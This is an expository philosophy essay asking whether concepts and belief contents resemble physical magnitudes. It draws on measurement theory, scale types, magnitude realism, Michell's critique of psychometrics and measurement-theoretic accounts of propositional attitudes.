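# Are Concepts Like Physical Magnitudes? Measurement, Natural Kinds and the Naturalisation of Meaning

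## What does it mean to compare a concept to a physical magnitude?

In the philosophy of mind, a concept is a constituent of thought. Anyone who can think that dogs bark has a concept of dogs, which philosophers write in capitals, DOG, to distinguish it from the word and the animals. A magnitude is a specific amount of a quantity. *Metaphysics of Quantity and the Limit of Phenomenal Concepts* calls mass a quantity and 5 kilograms one of its magnitudes. Some philosophers think that having a certain concept, or a thought with a certain meaning, is a real feature of a person that science could measure, roughly as it measures the person's mass. Others reply that meaning has no amount or unit, and that no inventory of physical properties will ever include it.

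Taking a side in this dispute as it stands is hard because the comparison can mean several things, and an argument against one of them may not apply to the others. Distinguishing them requires some vocabulary.

### Concepts, contents and vehicles

Suppose Ines lifts her neighbour's dog into a car and thinks that the dog is heavy. Her thought has parts, including DOG and HEAVY. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2003) starts from the view that such parts are concepts. Ines could use DOG again to think that the dog is wet, or HEAVY to think about a suitcase. The thought's content is what it represents, that the dog is heavy, and this determines when the thought is true. Its vehicle is the physical item in Ines that carries that content. *Naturalising Representational Content* (Shea 2013) makes the point with written sentences, whose ink marks are ordinary physical things with causes and effects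 but can also be true or false. The vehicle of Ines's thought is probably some process in her brain. It has a place and a duration, and its weight is nothing like the dog's.

Reference is the relation that the concept DOG has to dogs, and that the name "Bruno" has to this particular dog. If Ines feared that the dog was heavy instead of believing it, her attitude would change but its content would stay the same. Philosophers call belief, fear, hope and the other states that people report with a that-clause propositional attitudes. Crane's *Brentano on intentionality* traces the term to a 1904 paper by Bertrand Russell. Intentionality is the aboutness of such states, meaning that they are directed at something. It has no special tie to intending, despite the sound of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* makes clear that intentions are only one of the many kinds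 of state that have it.

The word "concept" is ambiguous. Psychologists often use it for all the information a person uses to sort and reason about things. In Ines's case, this includes that dogs bark, that they have four legs, and what her aunt's terrier was like. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls this stored information a "conception" and reserves "concept" for the mental representation that refers to dogs. Ines's conception changes whenever she learns something about dogs, but her concept still refers to dogs. An experiment that measures her conception therefore does not necessarily measure what her concept means.

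### Three views of what a concept is

The view that concepts are mental representations is the default in cognitive science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), but it is disputed. Its supporters defend it by what it explains. If Ines thinks that the dog is heavier than the suitcase, and that the suitcase is heavier than the cat, those two thoughts can cause her to think that the dog is heavier than the cat. Inner symbols with parts and a grammar would explain how this physical process can follow logic, much as they do in a computer. They would also explain how a finite brain can think an unbounded number of different thoughts. But the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that most people believe zebras do not wear overcoats in the wild, though they have never considered the matter. It is odd to suppose that each of them already had inner symbols expressing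 that belief.

On a rival view, concepts are abilities. To have the concept DOG is to be able to tell dogs from other things and to draw some sensible inferences about them. Michael Dummett, one of the view's defenders, argued that inner symbols explain nothing, because a symbol in the head needs a meaning just as a word does, and explaining that meaning by another symbol starts a regress. Critics reply that the abilities view explains little about how thinking proceeds or why there is no limit to the thoughts people can have.

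The remaining view is that concepts are abstract objects, usually the "senses" that the logician Gottlob Frege distinguished from the things words refer to. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to one man, but someone can be surprised to learn that Orwell is Blair, so the names must differ in something other than their referent. Christopher Peacocke adds that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, which sounds wrong if concepts are items in human heads. Defenders of mental representations answer that a type of representation can exist without any instances, just as a type of word can exist that nobody has uttered. One difficulty for the abstract view is that senses have no causes or effects, and "grasping" them is so far only a metaphor.

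The comparison with magnitudes fits some of these views better than others. Abilities often come in degrees. A child, for example, can be better or worse at telling dogs from wolves. An abstract sense looks like the wrong thing to measure, since it has no location and no effects. If it resembles anything in physics, it is more like the number 30 than the mass of a 30-kilogram dog. The thinker's relation to the sense might still be measurable. The views can also be combined, for instance by classifying mental representations by the senses they express. From here on, "concept" means a mental representation with a content, because the comparison is most tempting and easiest to test on that view.

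### Why aboutness looks unlike a physical property

Physics can explain how a dog is lifted, but it is harder to see how it could explain what makes Ines's brain process about the dog. Philosophers usually trace this worry to Franz Brentano. In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), he wrote that every mental phenomenon contains an object within itself, as something is loved in love and something is judged in judgement, and that no physical phenomenon does this.

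As Crane explains, Brentano's "physical phenomena" of 1874 are appearances, such as colours, sounds and warmth, so he was contrasting two sorts of appearance. He was not arguing that minds are non-physical. Roderick Chisholm turned the contrast into that argument in the 1950s, recasting it as a test for sentences about the mind, and W. V. Quine took it over from Chisholm in *Word and Object* (1960). The resulting dilemma was that either only minds have intentionality and it cannot be explained in other terms, or everything is physical, but not both.

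In 1911 Brentano added a remark that bears more directly on magnitudes. One house can be larger than another only if both exist, and the same holds for a cause and its effect. But when someone thinks of something, "the object of his thinking need not exist at all". Ines can think about Cerberus, the three-headed dog of Greek myth, as easily as about Bruno. Brentano therefore doubted whether thinking of something is really a relation or only resembles one.

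Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known modern form in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He supposed that when physicists finish their catalogue of the ultimate properties of things, it may include spin, charm and charge, but it will not include aboutness. He concluded that if aboutness is real, it must be identical with, or at least depend on, properties that are neither mental nor semantic.

The absence of aboutness from the list does not prove much by itself, since weight would not be on it either. Weight's absence is not a problem because physicists can explain how weight arises. The dog's 30 kilograms multiplied by the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface, about 9.8 newtons per kilogram, gives a weight of 294 newtons. To naturalise content is to explain meaning in a comparable way, by facts that can be stated without semantic or mental terms. Philosophers disagree about how close the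 parallel has to be. Fodor wanted sufficient conditions, stated without those terms, for one bit of the world to be about another. Shea asks for less. He wants illuminating explanatory connections between content and properties that are non-semantic, non-mental and non-normative, and he requires that content at least could supervene on the physical.

If content supervenes on the physical, two worlds alike in every physical respect are alike in what everybody in them thinks. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, finds no obvious reason why content must meet even this condition to be real. Reflection on moral concepts shows that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some other way, but reflection on the concept of belief shows nothing similar. Boghossian also explains why anyone who does accept supervenience needs a further theory. Supervenience implies that certain arrangements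 of molecules necessitate, say, a preference for one composer over another, which is baffling without a theory that makes the connection intelligible.

That seems right, so Fodor's remark is more a demand for an explanation than an argument against measurement. People compared weights on balances for thousands of years before Newton explained what weight was.

### Three claims in one comparison

With this vocabulary the comparison comes apart into claims that need separate evidence.

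- The kind claim: concepts form a natural kind, as gold does. The members of a natural kind share many properties for a common reason, so that what holds of some can be expected of the rest.
- The structure claim: having a certain content is a property with a measurable structure, as having a certain mass is. Contents stand in relations of more and less, or nearer and farther, that numbers can capture.
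- The ascription claim: saying what someone thinks works as measurement does. The proposition in the that-clause picks out a state of the person, as a number picks out a weight.

Gold illustrates what it means to call something a natural kind. Its atomic number makes it gold, as Margolis and Laurence note, not its colour or weight, and people had the concept GOLD long before they knew this. Concepts need not share a single defining property like this to form a kind. *Concepts* (2023), a chapter of the book *Cognitive Ontology*, proposes that concepts are functional kinds, which researchers tell apart partly by their origins and partly by what the thinker can recognise and infer with them.

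The structure claim has a long history in psychology. In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Charles Osgood and colleagues had people rate words on scales such as cold to warm and big to small, and extracted three main components from the ratings: evaluation, potency and activity. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) traces a line from that work to present-day models that place words or concepts in a space and treat distance as dissimilarity. Ratings alone do not establish the claim. It makes sense to call one body twice as massive as another, but, as the philosopher Ted Sider observes, one person can be wittier than another without literally having twice as much wit. Measurement theory studies what a property needs for such statements to be meaningful.

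A report of the dog's mass illustrates the ascription claim. Bruno's mass is 30 in kilograms and about 66 in pounds, and nothing about the dog makes 30 more correct than 66. We can use numbers to report masses because relations among numbers mirror relations among masses. Perhaps we can use propositions to report beliefs for a similar reason, with logical relations in place of arithmetical ones. Then "that the dog is heavy" would identify Ines's state without being a component of it.

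Any of these claims could be true without the others. Neuroscientists might find that all of Ines's concepts are symbols in a single brain system, all learned in one way and combined by one set of rules. Discoveries about DOG would then carry over to HEAVY, and the kind claim would be true. But the symbols might still represent their contents without degrees, and there might be no distances between those contents. A report of her thought might also translate a sentence in her head into English part by part, without using a scale.

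We might instead find that contents have well-defined distances, so that thoughts of dogs lie a measurable amount closer to thoughts of wolves than to thoughts of teapots, but that different kinds of representation carry them: a summary of typical features for DOG, a few remembered examples for SUITCASE, and a small theory for HEAVY. Results about one kind would not transfer to the others. A similar situation led the philosopher Edouard Machery to conclude that there are no concepts. The structure claim would still survive, because things can share a magnitude without forming a natural kind, as dogs, puddles and planets all have mass. Everyday reports of belief might also make no use of the distances, just as people named colours long before anyone arranged them by hue and brightness.

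Dennett's chess computer, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates how the ascription claim could hold on its own. It can make sense to describe the machine as thinking that it should get its queen out early, although its programmers know that nothing in it represents this. Dennett meant this as an objection to mental representations. It also shows how a proposition could index the overall pattern of a system's play, and help an opponent predict the next move, when the system contains no concept QUEEN that could belong to a kind and no inner content that could have an amount. For the description to be useful, something about the machine must still have a structure that the propositions mirror. That structure could be purely logical, consisting only of which descriptions fit together and which exclude each other.

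### Shape, weight and attraction

Even within the structure claim, "physical magnitude" covers properties that behave quite differently. Three make useful models for a concept's content.

Shape has structure but no single amount. Two angles fix the shape of a triangle, and a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 centimetres has the same shape as one with sides of 6, 8 and 10. Triangles can be more or less alike in shape, but none has more shape than another. If content is like this, it is no objection that DOG does not contain more meaning than HEAVY. Osgood's three components would then be more like the angles of a triangle than a reading on a scale.

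Weight has an amount, but the amount depends on where the object is. On the Moon, Bruno's weight would fall from 294 newtons to about 49, while his mass would stay at 30 kilograms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) uses mass and weight to introduce the difference between properties that things have purely because of the way they are and properties they have because of how they interact with the world. If concepts are like weight, two people could be alike inside and still think different thoughts because their surroundings differ.

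Gravitational attraction holds between two things. Newton's law gives its strength as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between their centres and G is a constant. A dog's weight is approximately the attraction between the dog and the Earth, so the weight and attraction models can describe the same situation. But the weight model treats weight as a property of the dog and leaves the Earth implicit, while the attraction model treats attraction as a relation between the dog and the Earth. On the attraction model, Ines's thought is a relation to Bruno himself.

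Gravity is the natural model for reference, but it fits badly in two ways. McGinn objects in *Is Reference a Pseudo Relation?* that gravity can be more or less intense, whereas a word either refers to a thing or does not. And nothing can attract Cerberus, who does not exist, though we can think about him, which is Brentano's point from 1911 again. Many philosophers answer the second difficulty by starting with thoughts about things that exist in space and time, such as Ines's thought about Bruno, and later explaining thoughts about mythical dogs as a derivative case.

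## What makes a property measurable?

A simple pan balance can show what measurement involves. Someone puts a stone on each pan. If one pan sinks, its stone is heavier, and if neither sinks, the stones weigh the same. This orders the stones by weight. The person can also combine two stones on one pan, an operation measurement theorists call concatenation, and look for a third stone that balances them. All of this can be done before any numbers are assigned to the stones.

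Suppose that stones a and b balance each other, and that together they balance stone c. If we give a the number 1, we should give b the number 1 as well, and c the number 2. Relations among the numbers then mirror relations among the stones. A larger number goes with a heavier stone, and the number for a heap is the sum of the numbers for the stones in it. In symbols, let x ≾ y mean that x is no heavier than y, and let x ∘ y be the heap of x and y. An assignment f of numbers to objects mirrors what happens on the balance if, for all x and y:

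- x ≾ y exactly when f(x) ≤ f(y)
- f(x ∘ y) = f(x) + f(y)

A representation theorem is a proof that such an f exists whenever the physical relations meet certain conditions. The philosopher Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Joseph Zinnes listed one set of conditions in 1963, and Peacocke reproduces their list in *Magnitudes* (2014). Applied to weight, the conditions are as follows. If x is no heavier than y, and y is no heavier than z, then x is no heavier than z. The grouping of objects within a heap makes no difference. Adding the same object to both pans does not change their order. If x is heavier than y, adding some object to y would make up the difference. A heap outweighs each of its parts. Enough copies of any object, however light, will match or outweigh any other object.

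The proof constructs f by counting. In Suppes and Zinnes's example, a sample of ferric salt weighs 1.679 grams. With a one-gram weight as the unit, the sample outweighs one unit but not two. Ten such samples outweigh 16 units but not 17, a hundred outweigh 167 but not 168, and a thousand exactly balance 1,679. Each round of counting narrows the range, and the conditions guarantee that the rounds are consistent and converge on one number.

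Choosing another unit changes the numbers, and a uniqueness theorem states how they can differ. For weight, if f and g both preserve the order and addition found with the balance, then g(x) = k·f(x) for some positive constant k. The stones numbered 1, 1 and 2 could therefore be numbered 5, 5 and 10, but not 1, 1 and 4. Squaring the numbers keeps their order but does not preserve addition, because a and b together balance c, yet 1 + 1 is not 4. Adding 1 to each number fails for the same reason, since 2 + 2 is not 3. "Stone c weighs twice as much as stone a" is therefore a statement about the stones that is true in any unit, while "stone c weighs 2" is incomplete without a unit.

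Even the use of addition is partly a convention. If we replace each number n by 2 to the power n, the stones' numbers become 2, 2 and 4, and heaping corresponds to multiplying. These numbers carry the same information about the stones but are less convenient.

Real balances do not quite meet the conditions. A balance that cannot register differences of less than a gram will balance stones of 10.0 and 10.6 grams, and stones of 10.6 and 11.2 grams, but not stones of 10.0 and 11.2 grams. Not every pair of objects can be combined, either. The theorems describe an idealised balance, and philosophers disagree about what it idealises.

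### Scales and the statements they support

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales in 1946 by how freely one can change the numbers without losing information. *Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists all his scale types, three of which matter most here.

| Scale | Permitted changes | What survives them | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any change that keeps the order | More and less | Mohs hardness |
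| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding any constant | Ratios of differences | Celsius, Fahrenheit |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | Ratios of amounts | Kilograms, kelvins |

The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Changing diamond's 10 to 1,000 would still fit every scratch test, so it makes no sense to call diamond ten times as hard as talc on this basis. Hardness itself may still have more than an order, since other tests, such as Brinell's and Vickers's, yield ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*.

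On an interval scale, differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary, so ratios of values depend on the scale chosen. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit involves multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, so 20°C and 10°C become 68°F and 50°F, and the first value is no longer twice the second. Ratios of differences stay the same. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice a rise from 10°C to 20°C, and in Fahrenheit the rises are 36 and 18 degrees. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, so ratios of its values are meaningful. On that scale, 20°C is only about 3.5 per cent higher than 10°C.

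Temperatures also do not add up when things are combined, since pouring together two cups of water at 20°C does not make water at 40°C. The physicist Norman Campbell thought that a property could be measured in its own right only if objects could be combined so that their amounts of it added up, so he rejected the measurement of sensations. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey showed that measurement does not require this. Their method, conjoint measurement, starts from two factors with a joint effect. For instance, the volume of a fixed quantity of gas depends on both its temperature and its pressure. If the order of the volumes follows certain patterns as the two factors vary, the experimenter can construct additive scales for temperature and pressure without measuring volume. So the fact that thoughts cannot be laid end to end does not rule out measuring them.

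### Measurement without a single number

Some measurable properties do not have an amount. The official vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference, usually a unit (entry *1.1 quantity*). A note adds that vectors and tensors, which have several numerical components, also count as quantities.

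The shape of a triangle, which served earlier as a model for content, takes more than one number to measure. We can describe it with two ratios by dividing the shortest side and the middle side by the longest. A triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 gets the pair (0.6, 0.8), and so does every enlargement of it. An equilateral triangle gets (1, 1), and a thin one with sides of 3, 10 and 10 gets (0.3, 1). The two ratios fix the shape, and since each pair is a point on a plane, we can compare shapes by the distance between their points. The 3-4-5 triangle is 0.36 from the thin triangle and 0.45 from the equilateral one, so on this measure it is more like the thin one.

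The two smaller angles also fix a triangle's shape. They are about 37° and 53° for the 3-4-5 triangle, 60° and 60° for the equilateral one, and 17° and 81° for the thin one. Using these pairs as coordinates, we get a distance of about 24 units from the 3-4-5 triangle to the equilateral one and 34 to the thin one. This reverses the earlier comparison, though both sets of coordinates are correct. So coordinates can identify every shape without determining which shapes are most alike. Any proposal to measure how far apart two concepts are must therefore justify its choice of distance separately.

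Rizza (2025), in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*, argues that a scale need not use numbers, provided that people can decode the facts from whatever it uses instead. In one of his examples, a sender divides a map of the sea into 35 squares and transmits a string of 35 digits, with a 1 for each square that contains an island and a 0 for each square that doesn't. The receiver factorises 35 into 5 and 7, draws a grid with 5 rows and 7 columns, and marks the islands. The string encodes the islands' positions without resembling the sea. Propositions might similarly encode states of mind, if there are rules for decoding them.

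### Are magnitudes real?

This leaves open what the numbers represent. They might represent only relations among objects, such as which stones balance which. Or they might represent weights, real properties of the objects that explain why the pans balance or tip.

Suppes and Zinnes favoured the more economical view. They suggested replacing "this sample of ferric salt weighs 1.679 grams" with a statement about two relations: the sample's mass is 1.679 times that of a gram weight in the laboratory, and the manufacturer has certified how that weight compares with the standard kilogram near Paris. Peacocke objects that this gives the evidence for the sample's weight, and that evidence can mislead, since a thief might have filed down the standard.

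A more careful version leaves out the manufacturer. On this version, the sample belongs to a system of objects that we can order and combine, and if a chosen object in the system gets the number 1, the sample gets 1.679. Peacocke thinks this still brings irrelevant objects into explanations. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow. An avalanche flattens a forest because its momentum is above a certain threshold, and it would have done so whatever anyone had done to a piece of metal in Paris. He concludes that the magnitude itself, which exists independently of any unit, explains these effects.

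Peacocke keeps the theorems but takes their conditions to be about weights instead of stones, so that one weight is the sum of two others whether or not anyone can heap the objects together. Brent Mundy had proposed a similar reading in 1987, partly because the older one relied on heaps that could never exist. Peacocke also takes physical laws to be about magnitudes. He reads Newton's F = ma as the claim that the ratio of any two forces is the ratio of the masses multiplied by the ratio of the accelerations. This avoids multiplying a mass by an acceleration, which the equation seems to require and which is hard to make sense of without units.

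Wolff (2023), in *The Philosophical Significance of the Representational Theory of Measurement*, gives the theorems a more modest role, as semantic foundations for measurement. As Marshall explains in *Extensive Magnitudes* (2023), this means they show how to use structures of numbers as representations. A realist can object that the theorems then relate one mathematical structure to another without settling how either relates to the physical world.

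*Against Magnitude Realism* (Lee 2023) is the most direct reply to Peacocke. Lee accepts that things have temperatures, but asks whether a temperature is anything more than the facts on which it depends. If we know how all the molecules in a gas are moving, we can work out their average kinetic energy. On what Lee calls a "lightweight" view, having a certain temperature is just having a certain average kinetic energy. On a "heavyweight" view, temperature is a further feature of the gas, which some law must link to the motion of the molecules. Lee points out that this law would need an arbitrary constant. We could then conceive of a world in which every temperature was twice as high and everything else was the same. On the heavyweight view that world would really be different from ours, but the difference seems to be only one of description.

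Lee also argues that lightweight magnitudes are no worse for explaining things. If temperature turned out to be lightweight, we would have no reason to stop citing it to explain why a pan of milk boils over, because the same laws and counterfactuals would hold. A defender of relations can say that a bicycle weighs 5 kilograms when a suitable mapping of objects onto an abstract structure assigns it a certain place. This need not involve any particular lump of metal, such as the one in Paris. Lee admits that this account makes everyday talk of weight harder to interpret, but he thinks physics should decide whether masses or mass relations are basic.

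Lee seems to be right about explanation, so comparing content with a magnitude requires fewer assumptions. Content could be measurable without being an extra ingredient of the world. But Peacocke's examples do count against the more extreme view that a magnitude is nothing but the result of a procedure. The physicist Percy Bridgman held something like this view in 1927, and concluded that length measured with rulers and length measured by timing pulses of light were, strictly speaking, different concepts. A psychologist who thought of content this way could not ask whether two methods had measured the same meaning, since each method would by definition have its own.

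### Michell's objection

Suppose two people in one group both rate their own happiness as 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two people in another group choose 2 and 5. The first group has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the ratings are only ordinal, we may relabel the 5 as a 9, as long as we also raise the 6 and 7 above it. The averages are then 4 and 5.5, so the second group has the higher average. Larroulet Philippi notes in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* that researchers routinely use such averages to judge social policies and antidepressants.

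The psychologist Joel Michell has pressed this problem for decades. In *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (1997), he distinguished the scientific task of showing that an attribute is quantitative from the instrumental task of devising procedures for estimating its amounts. In *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics* (2000), he accused psychometricians, who design tests of ability, personality and attitudes, of going straight to the instrumental task. He thinks Stevens made this easy by defining measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to a rule. Under that definition any consistent rule will do, and nobody has to find out whether the attribute has the structure of a quantity. Michell calls this a pathology of science because the discipline has accepted the hypothesis that its attributes are quantitative without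 seriously testing it, and has also hidden the omission. By 2008, in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, he was complaining that psychometricians hardly recognise that this is a hypothesis.

Conjoint measurement offers a way to test whether a property is quantitative. Suppose that performance on a test question increases with the sum of the person's ability and the question's easiness. If Ana does at least as well on question 2 as Ben does on question 1, and Ben does at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 2, then Ana must do at least as well on question 3 as Carl does on question 1. When we add the two comparisons, Ben's ability and the easiness of question 2 appear on both sides and cancel out. This condition, called double cancellation, uses only the order of the performances, and real performances might violate it.

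The main reply is *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), by Borsboom and Mellenbergh. They concede that Michell is right about classical test theory, which defines a person's true score as the average over an imaginary infinity of repeated tests. Since anyone can imagine such an average for any test, no result could count against the theory. But they argue that his objection largely misses item response theory, whose models predict the pattern of answers. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability p, where

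ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

The probability p is one half when ability equals difficulty, and about 0.73 when ability is one unit higher. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero is arbitrary, as it is on the Celsius scale. Because p depends only on ability minus difficulty, Borsboom and Mellenbergh can present the model as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for error. Without that allowance, anyone who answered a hard question correctly would have to answer every easier one correctly, and few if any psychological tests show this pattern.

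Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that researchers regularly reject item response models when the data do not fit. A bad fit does not show which assumption has failed. The attribute may not be quantitative, the answers may depend on more than one attribute, or the curve relating the attribute to the answers may have the wrong shape. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard this as normal in science, where researchers test hypotheses jointly. Michell replied in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* that he was criticising psychometricians, not their models. He also thought that Borsboom and Mellenbergh had misread the physicist Pierre Duhem, the source of their point about testing, because what an experiment tests depends on what the experimenter already accepts.

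Borsboom and Mellenbergh show that it is an exaggeration to say that nobody has ever subjected the quantitative hypothesis to a test it could fail. Still, a good fit supports the hypothesis only indirectly, and does not establish which attribute the test is measuring. A more radical worry is that some attributes have only an order, with no further structure for a better test to find. The nineteenth-century physiologist Johannes von Kries thought so, and said that he could attach no meaning to one pain's being exactly ten times as strong as another. Larroulet Philippi examines several versions of this argument and finds that none of them should make optimists give up, though he thinks it is now up to the optimists to achieve what they hope for. They cite temperature most often as a precedent.

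### How temperature became measurable

Before thermometers, people ordered things from hot to cold by touch, which is unreliable. Water from a deep well can feel warm in winter and cool in summer even though its temperature has barely changed. The thermoscope, a tube with no numbered scale in which air or a liquid expands when heated, gave a steadier order. People had reason to trust it because it mostly agreed with touch, and they could then use it to correct touch.

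Assigning numbers to temperatures was harder. Suppose an instrument maker marks a mercury tube and an alcohol tube at the same two fixed temperatures and divides the space between the marks into 100 equal parts. Somewhere in between, the mercury may stand at 50 when the alcohol stands at 45, because the two liquids expand differently. To find out which expands evenly, one would have to plot each liquid's expansion against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there was no fact about which liquid expands evenly until people agreed on a standard liquid.

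In his 2004 book on the history of temperature, the philosopher Hasok Chang describes a less arbitrary way out, which he calls epistemic iteration. At each stage, investigators start from the best standard they have, without proof that it is correct, and use it to construct a better one, which then corrects the original. Physicists used more stable thermometers to test their theories of heat more precisely, and the improved theories then helped them make thermometers more stable still. Larroulet Philippi describes how investigators gradually built up the justification for the numbers in this way. They proposed relations between temperature and other quantities, protected their instruments from changes in air pressure and differences between flasks, and checked whether the readings led to successful predictions. They could also check a mercury thermometer against a gas thermometer, which does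 not rely on assumptions about how mercury expands.

Chang notes that scientists assume a body has at most one temperature in a given situation. He thinks this principle is part of our basic conception of a physical property, and that neither logic nor experience justifies it. Peacocke replies that the principle follows from a uniqueness theorem. If temperatures have the right structure, choosing a zero and a unit leaves only one possible value for each temperature. We need experience to find out whether anything has that structure and whether a given instrument tracks it.

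Much of this work came before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules, just as people used balances long before Newton. But success in measuring temperature does not show that meaning can be measured too. Michell warned, in a later paper that Larroulet Philippi quotes, that some attributes first known as matters of degree turned out to be quantitative, but it does not follow that all of them will.

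### Four tests for content

The cases of weight, shape and temperature suggest four tests for a theory that treats the content of concepts as something like a magnitude.

- Structure: contents must stand in relations that hold whether or not anyone labels them, as "heavier than" holds among stones. Similarity and logical consequence are candidates. The theory has to name the relations and give evidence that they obey the laws it needs.
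- Uniqueness: the theory must state which other assignments of contents would do just as well. If two very different assignments mirror the relations equally well, only what they have in common is a fact about the thinker.
- Agreement: methods that rely on different assumptions should give the same results, within error. People's judgements of similarity and recordings of their brain activity might be two such methods. Agreement proves little if both share a bias.
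- Explanation: differences in content must help to explain other things, in generalisations that would still hold if circumstances were somewhat different.

We need the last test because it is easy to invent a magnitude that passes the others. Lee recounts Peacocke's example of a magnitude calculated for each continent by adding up the heights of the tallest mountain in every country and dividing by the number of cars on the continent. It has an order and a well-defined ratio scale, and two teams of surveyors could arrive at it independently, but it doesn't cause anything.

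Failing one of these tests does not by itself refute a theory of content. Peacocke describes the choices scientists face when an instrument gives different values in what seem to be the same circumstances. They can decide that the circumstances were different, that the instrument is a poor one, or that there was never any such magnitude. Scientists came to the last conclusion about cold, which some scientists and philosophers once took to be as real as heat.

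## Is ascribing a belief like stating a weight?

Ines believes that Bruno is heavy, so she bends her knees before she lifts him. If she believed he was light, she would just scoop him up. Her belief affects what her muscles do. This is unsurprising, but a common account of belief makes it hard to understand.

On that account, believing is a relation between a person and a proposition. Margolis and Laurence (2007) explain the attraction in *The Ontology of Concepts*. If Jill and Bob both believe that grass is green, there seems to be one thing they both believe. People who speak no English can believe it too, so it is not an English sentence. It has no location, and it would have existed even if nobody had ever believed it, so it is an abstract object. But abstract objects have no effects. The proposition that Bruno is heavy cannot move Ines's muscles, and it is not clear how a relation to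 that proposition could affect them either.

We could resolve this conflict by denying that beliefs cause actions, or by arguing that relations to abstract objects can be causes, but neither option is appealing. The remaining option is to deny that believing is a relation to a proposition, and a comparison with physical magnitudes seems to make this easy. *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (Matthews 2011) traces the comparison to the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Robert Stalnaker and others began to liken reports of belief to reports of mass, length and temperature.

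When we say that Bruno weighs 30 kilograms, we mention a dog and a number. Numbers are abstract and have no effects, yet nobody worries about how Bruno's weight can tip a balance. The sensible view is that the weight tips the balance and the number only identifies which weight it is. If his weight really were a relation to the number 30, it would have the same causal problem as belief. If the ascription claim is right, the proposition that Bruno is heavy likewise only identifies Ines's state, and the state makes her bend her knees. We can call the view that propositions are an index of mental states the measurement analogy.

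We can accept the analogy without changing how we analyse English. Davies (1999), in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, notes that Donald Davidson thought a theory of meaning must treat "believes" as relating a person to a sentence that gives the content of the belief. Someone can accept this and still deny that the state of believing is itself a relation between two things, just as the verb "weighs" relates a dog to a number even though the dog's weight is not a relation to a number.

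### What propositions would have to mirror

For the analogy to hold, propositions must be able to mirror relations between beliefs, as numbers can mirror relations between weights. Carr, in *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction*, gives a deliberately simple model of how this could work. Some beliefs rationally exclude each other, some require others, and some are independent, and sets can mirror all these relations. We give beliefs that exclude each other sets with no members in common. If one belief requires another, the first belief's set is contained in the second's. If two beliefs are independent, their sets overlap, but neither contains the other.

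Suppose only two things about Bruno can vary: whether he is heavy or light, and whether he is wet or dry. This leaves four possibilities, or "possible worlds". He is heavy and wet in world 1, heavy and dry in world 2, light and wet in world 3, and light and dry in world 4.

| Belief | Set of worlds |
|---|---|
| Bruno is heavy | 1, 2 |
| Bruno is light | 3, 4 |
| Bruno is wet | 1, 3 |
| Bruno is heavy and wet | 1 |

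The first two sets have no members in common, since nobody can rationally believe that Bruno is both heavy and light. The last set is contained in both the first and the third, since anyone who believes that he is heavy and wet should believe that he is heavy and that he is wet.

Carr points out that sets of pizzas or stars would mirror these relations equally well, if there were enough of them. We could also swap worlds 2 and 3 throughout the table. The belief that Bruno is heavy would then get worlds 1 and 3, and the belief that he is wet would get worlds 1 and 2, but every relation of overlap and inclusion would stay the same. So logical relations alone do not distinguish a belief about weight from a belief about water.

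Carr's model therefore also includes causes. It assigns to each belief the worlds containing the facts that tend to cause it, and to each desire the worlds containing the facts it tends to bring about. Lifting a heavy dog tends to cause one of Ines's beliefs, and seeing a dripping coat tends to cause another, so we can no longer swap the two beliefs. Carr admits that this ignores false beliefs. A small dog with a thick coat can cause the belief that it is heavy, so a serious theory would have to specify which causes count.

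### Matthews's account

Robert Matthews has worked out the analogy in more detail in an article (1994) and a book (2007), both called *The measure of mind*. He opposes what he calls the Received View, whose best-known defender is Fodor. On this view, a belief is an inner sentence that plays a certain role, and thinking is computation on such sentences. In the chapter *Troubles with the Received View* (2007), Matthews examines two arguments for it. One is that inner sentences would explain the familiar properties of beliefs. The other is that cognitive science presupposes inner sentences, so its successes support them. He thinks these arguments give the view little support.

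On Matthews's own account, set out in *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement-Theoretic Account* (2007), we measure states that exist inside people and have effects. He calls these states intentional aptitudes, and Ruhr University Bochum's profile, *Robert Matthews*, describes his view of them as dispositionalist, meaning roughly that to have a belief is to be disposed to think and act in certain ways. We measure these states with the system of propositions that we express with that-clauses, along with the logical and evidential relations among those propositions. Matthews accepts the obligations that come with talk of measurement. He informally sketches a representation theorem for attitudes and asks when two reports attribute the same attitude, which is his version of the question of uniqueness.

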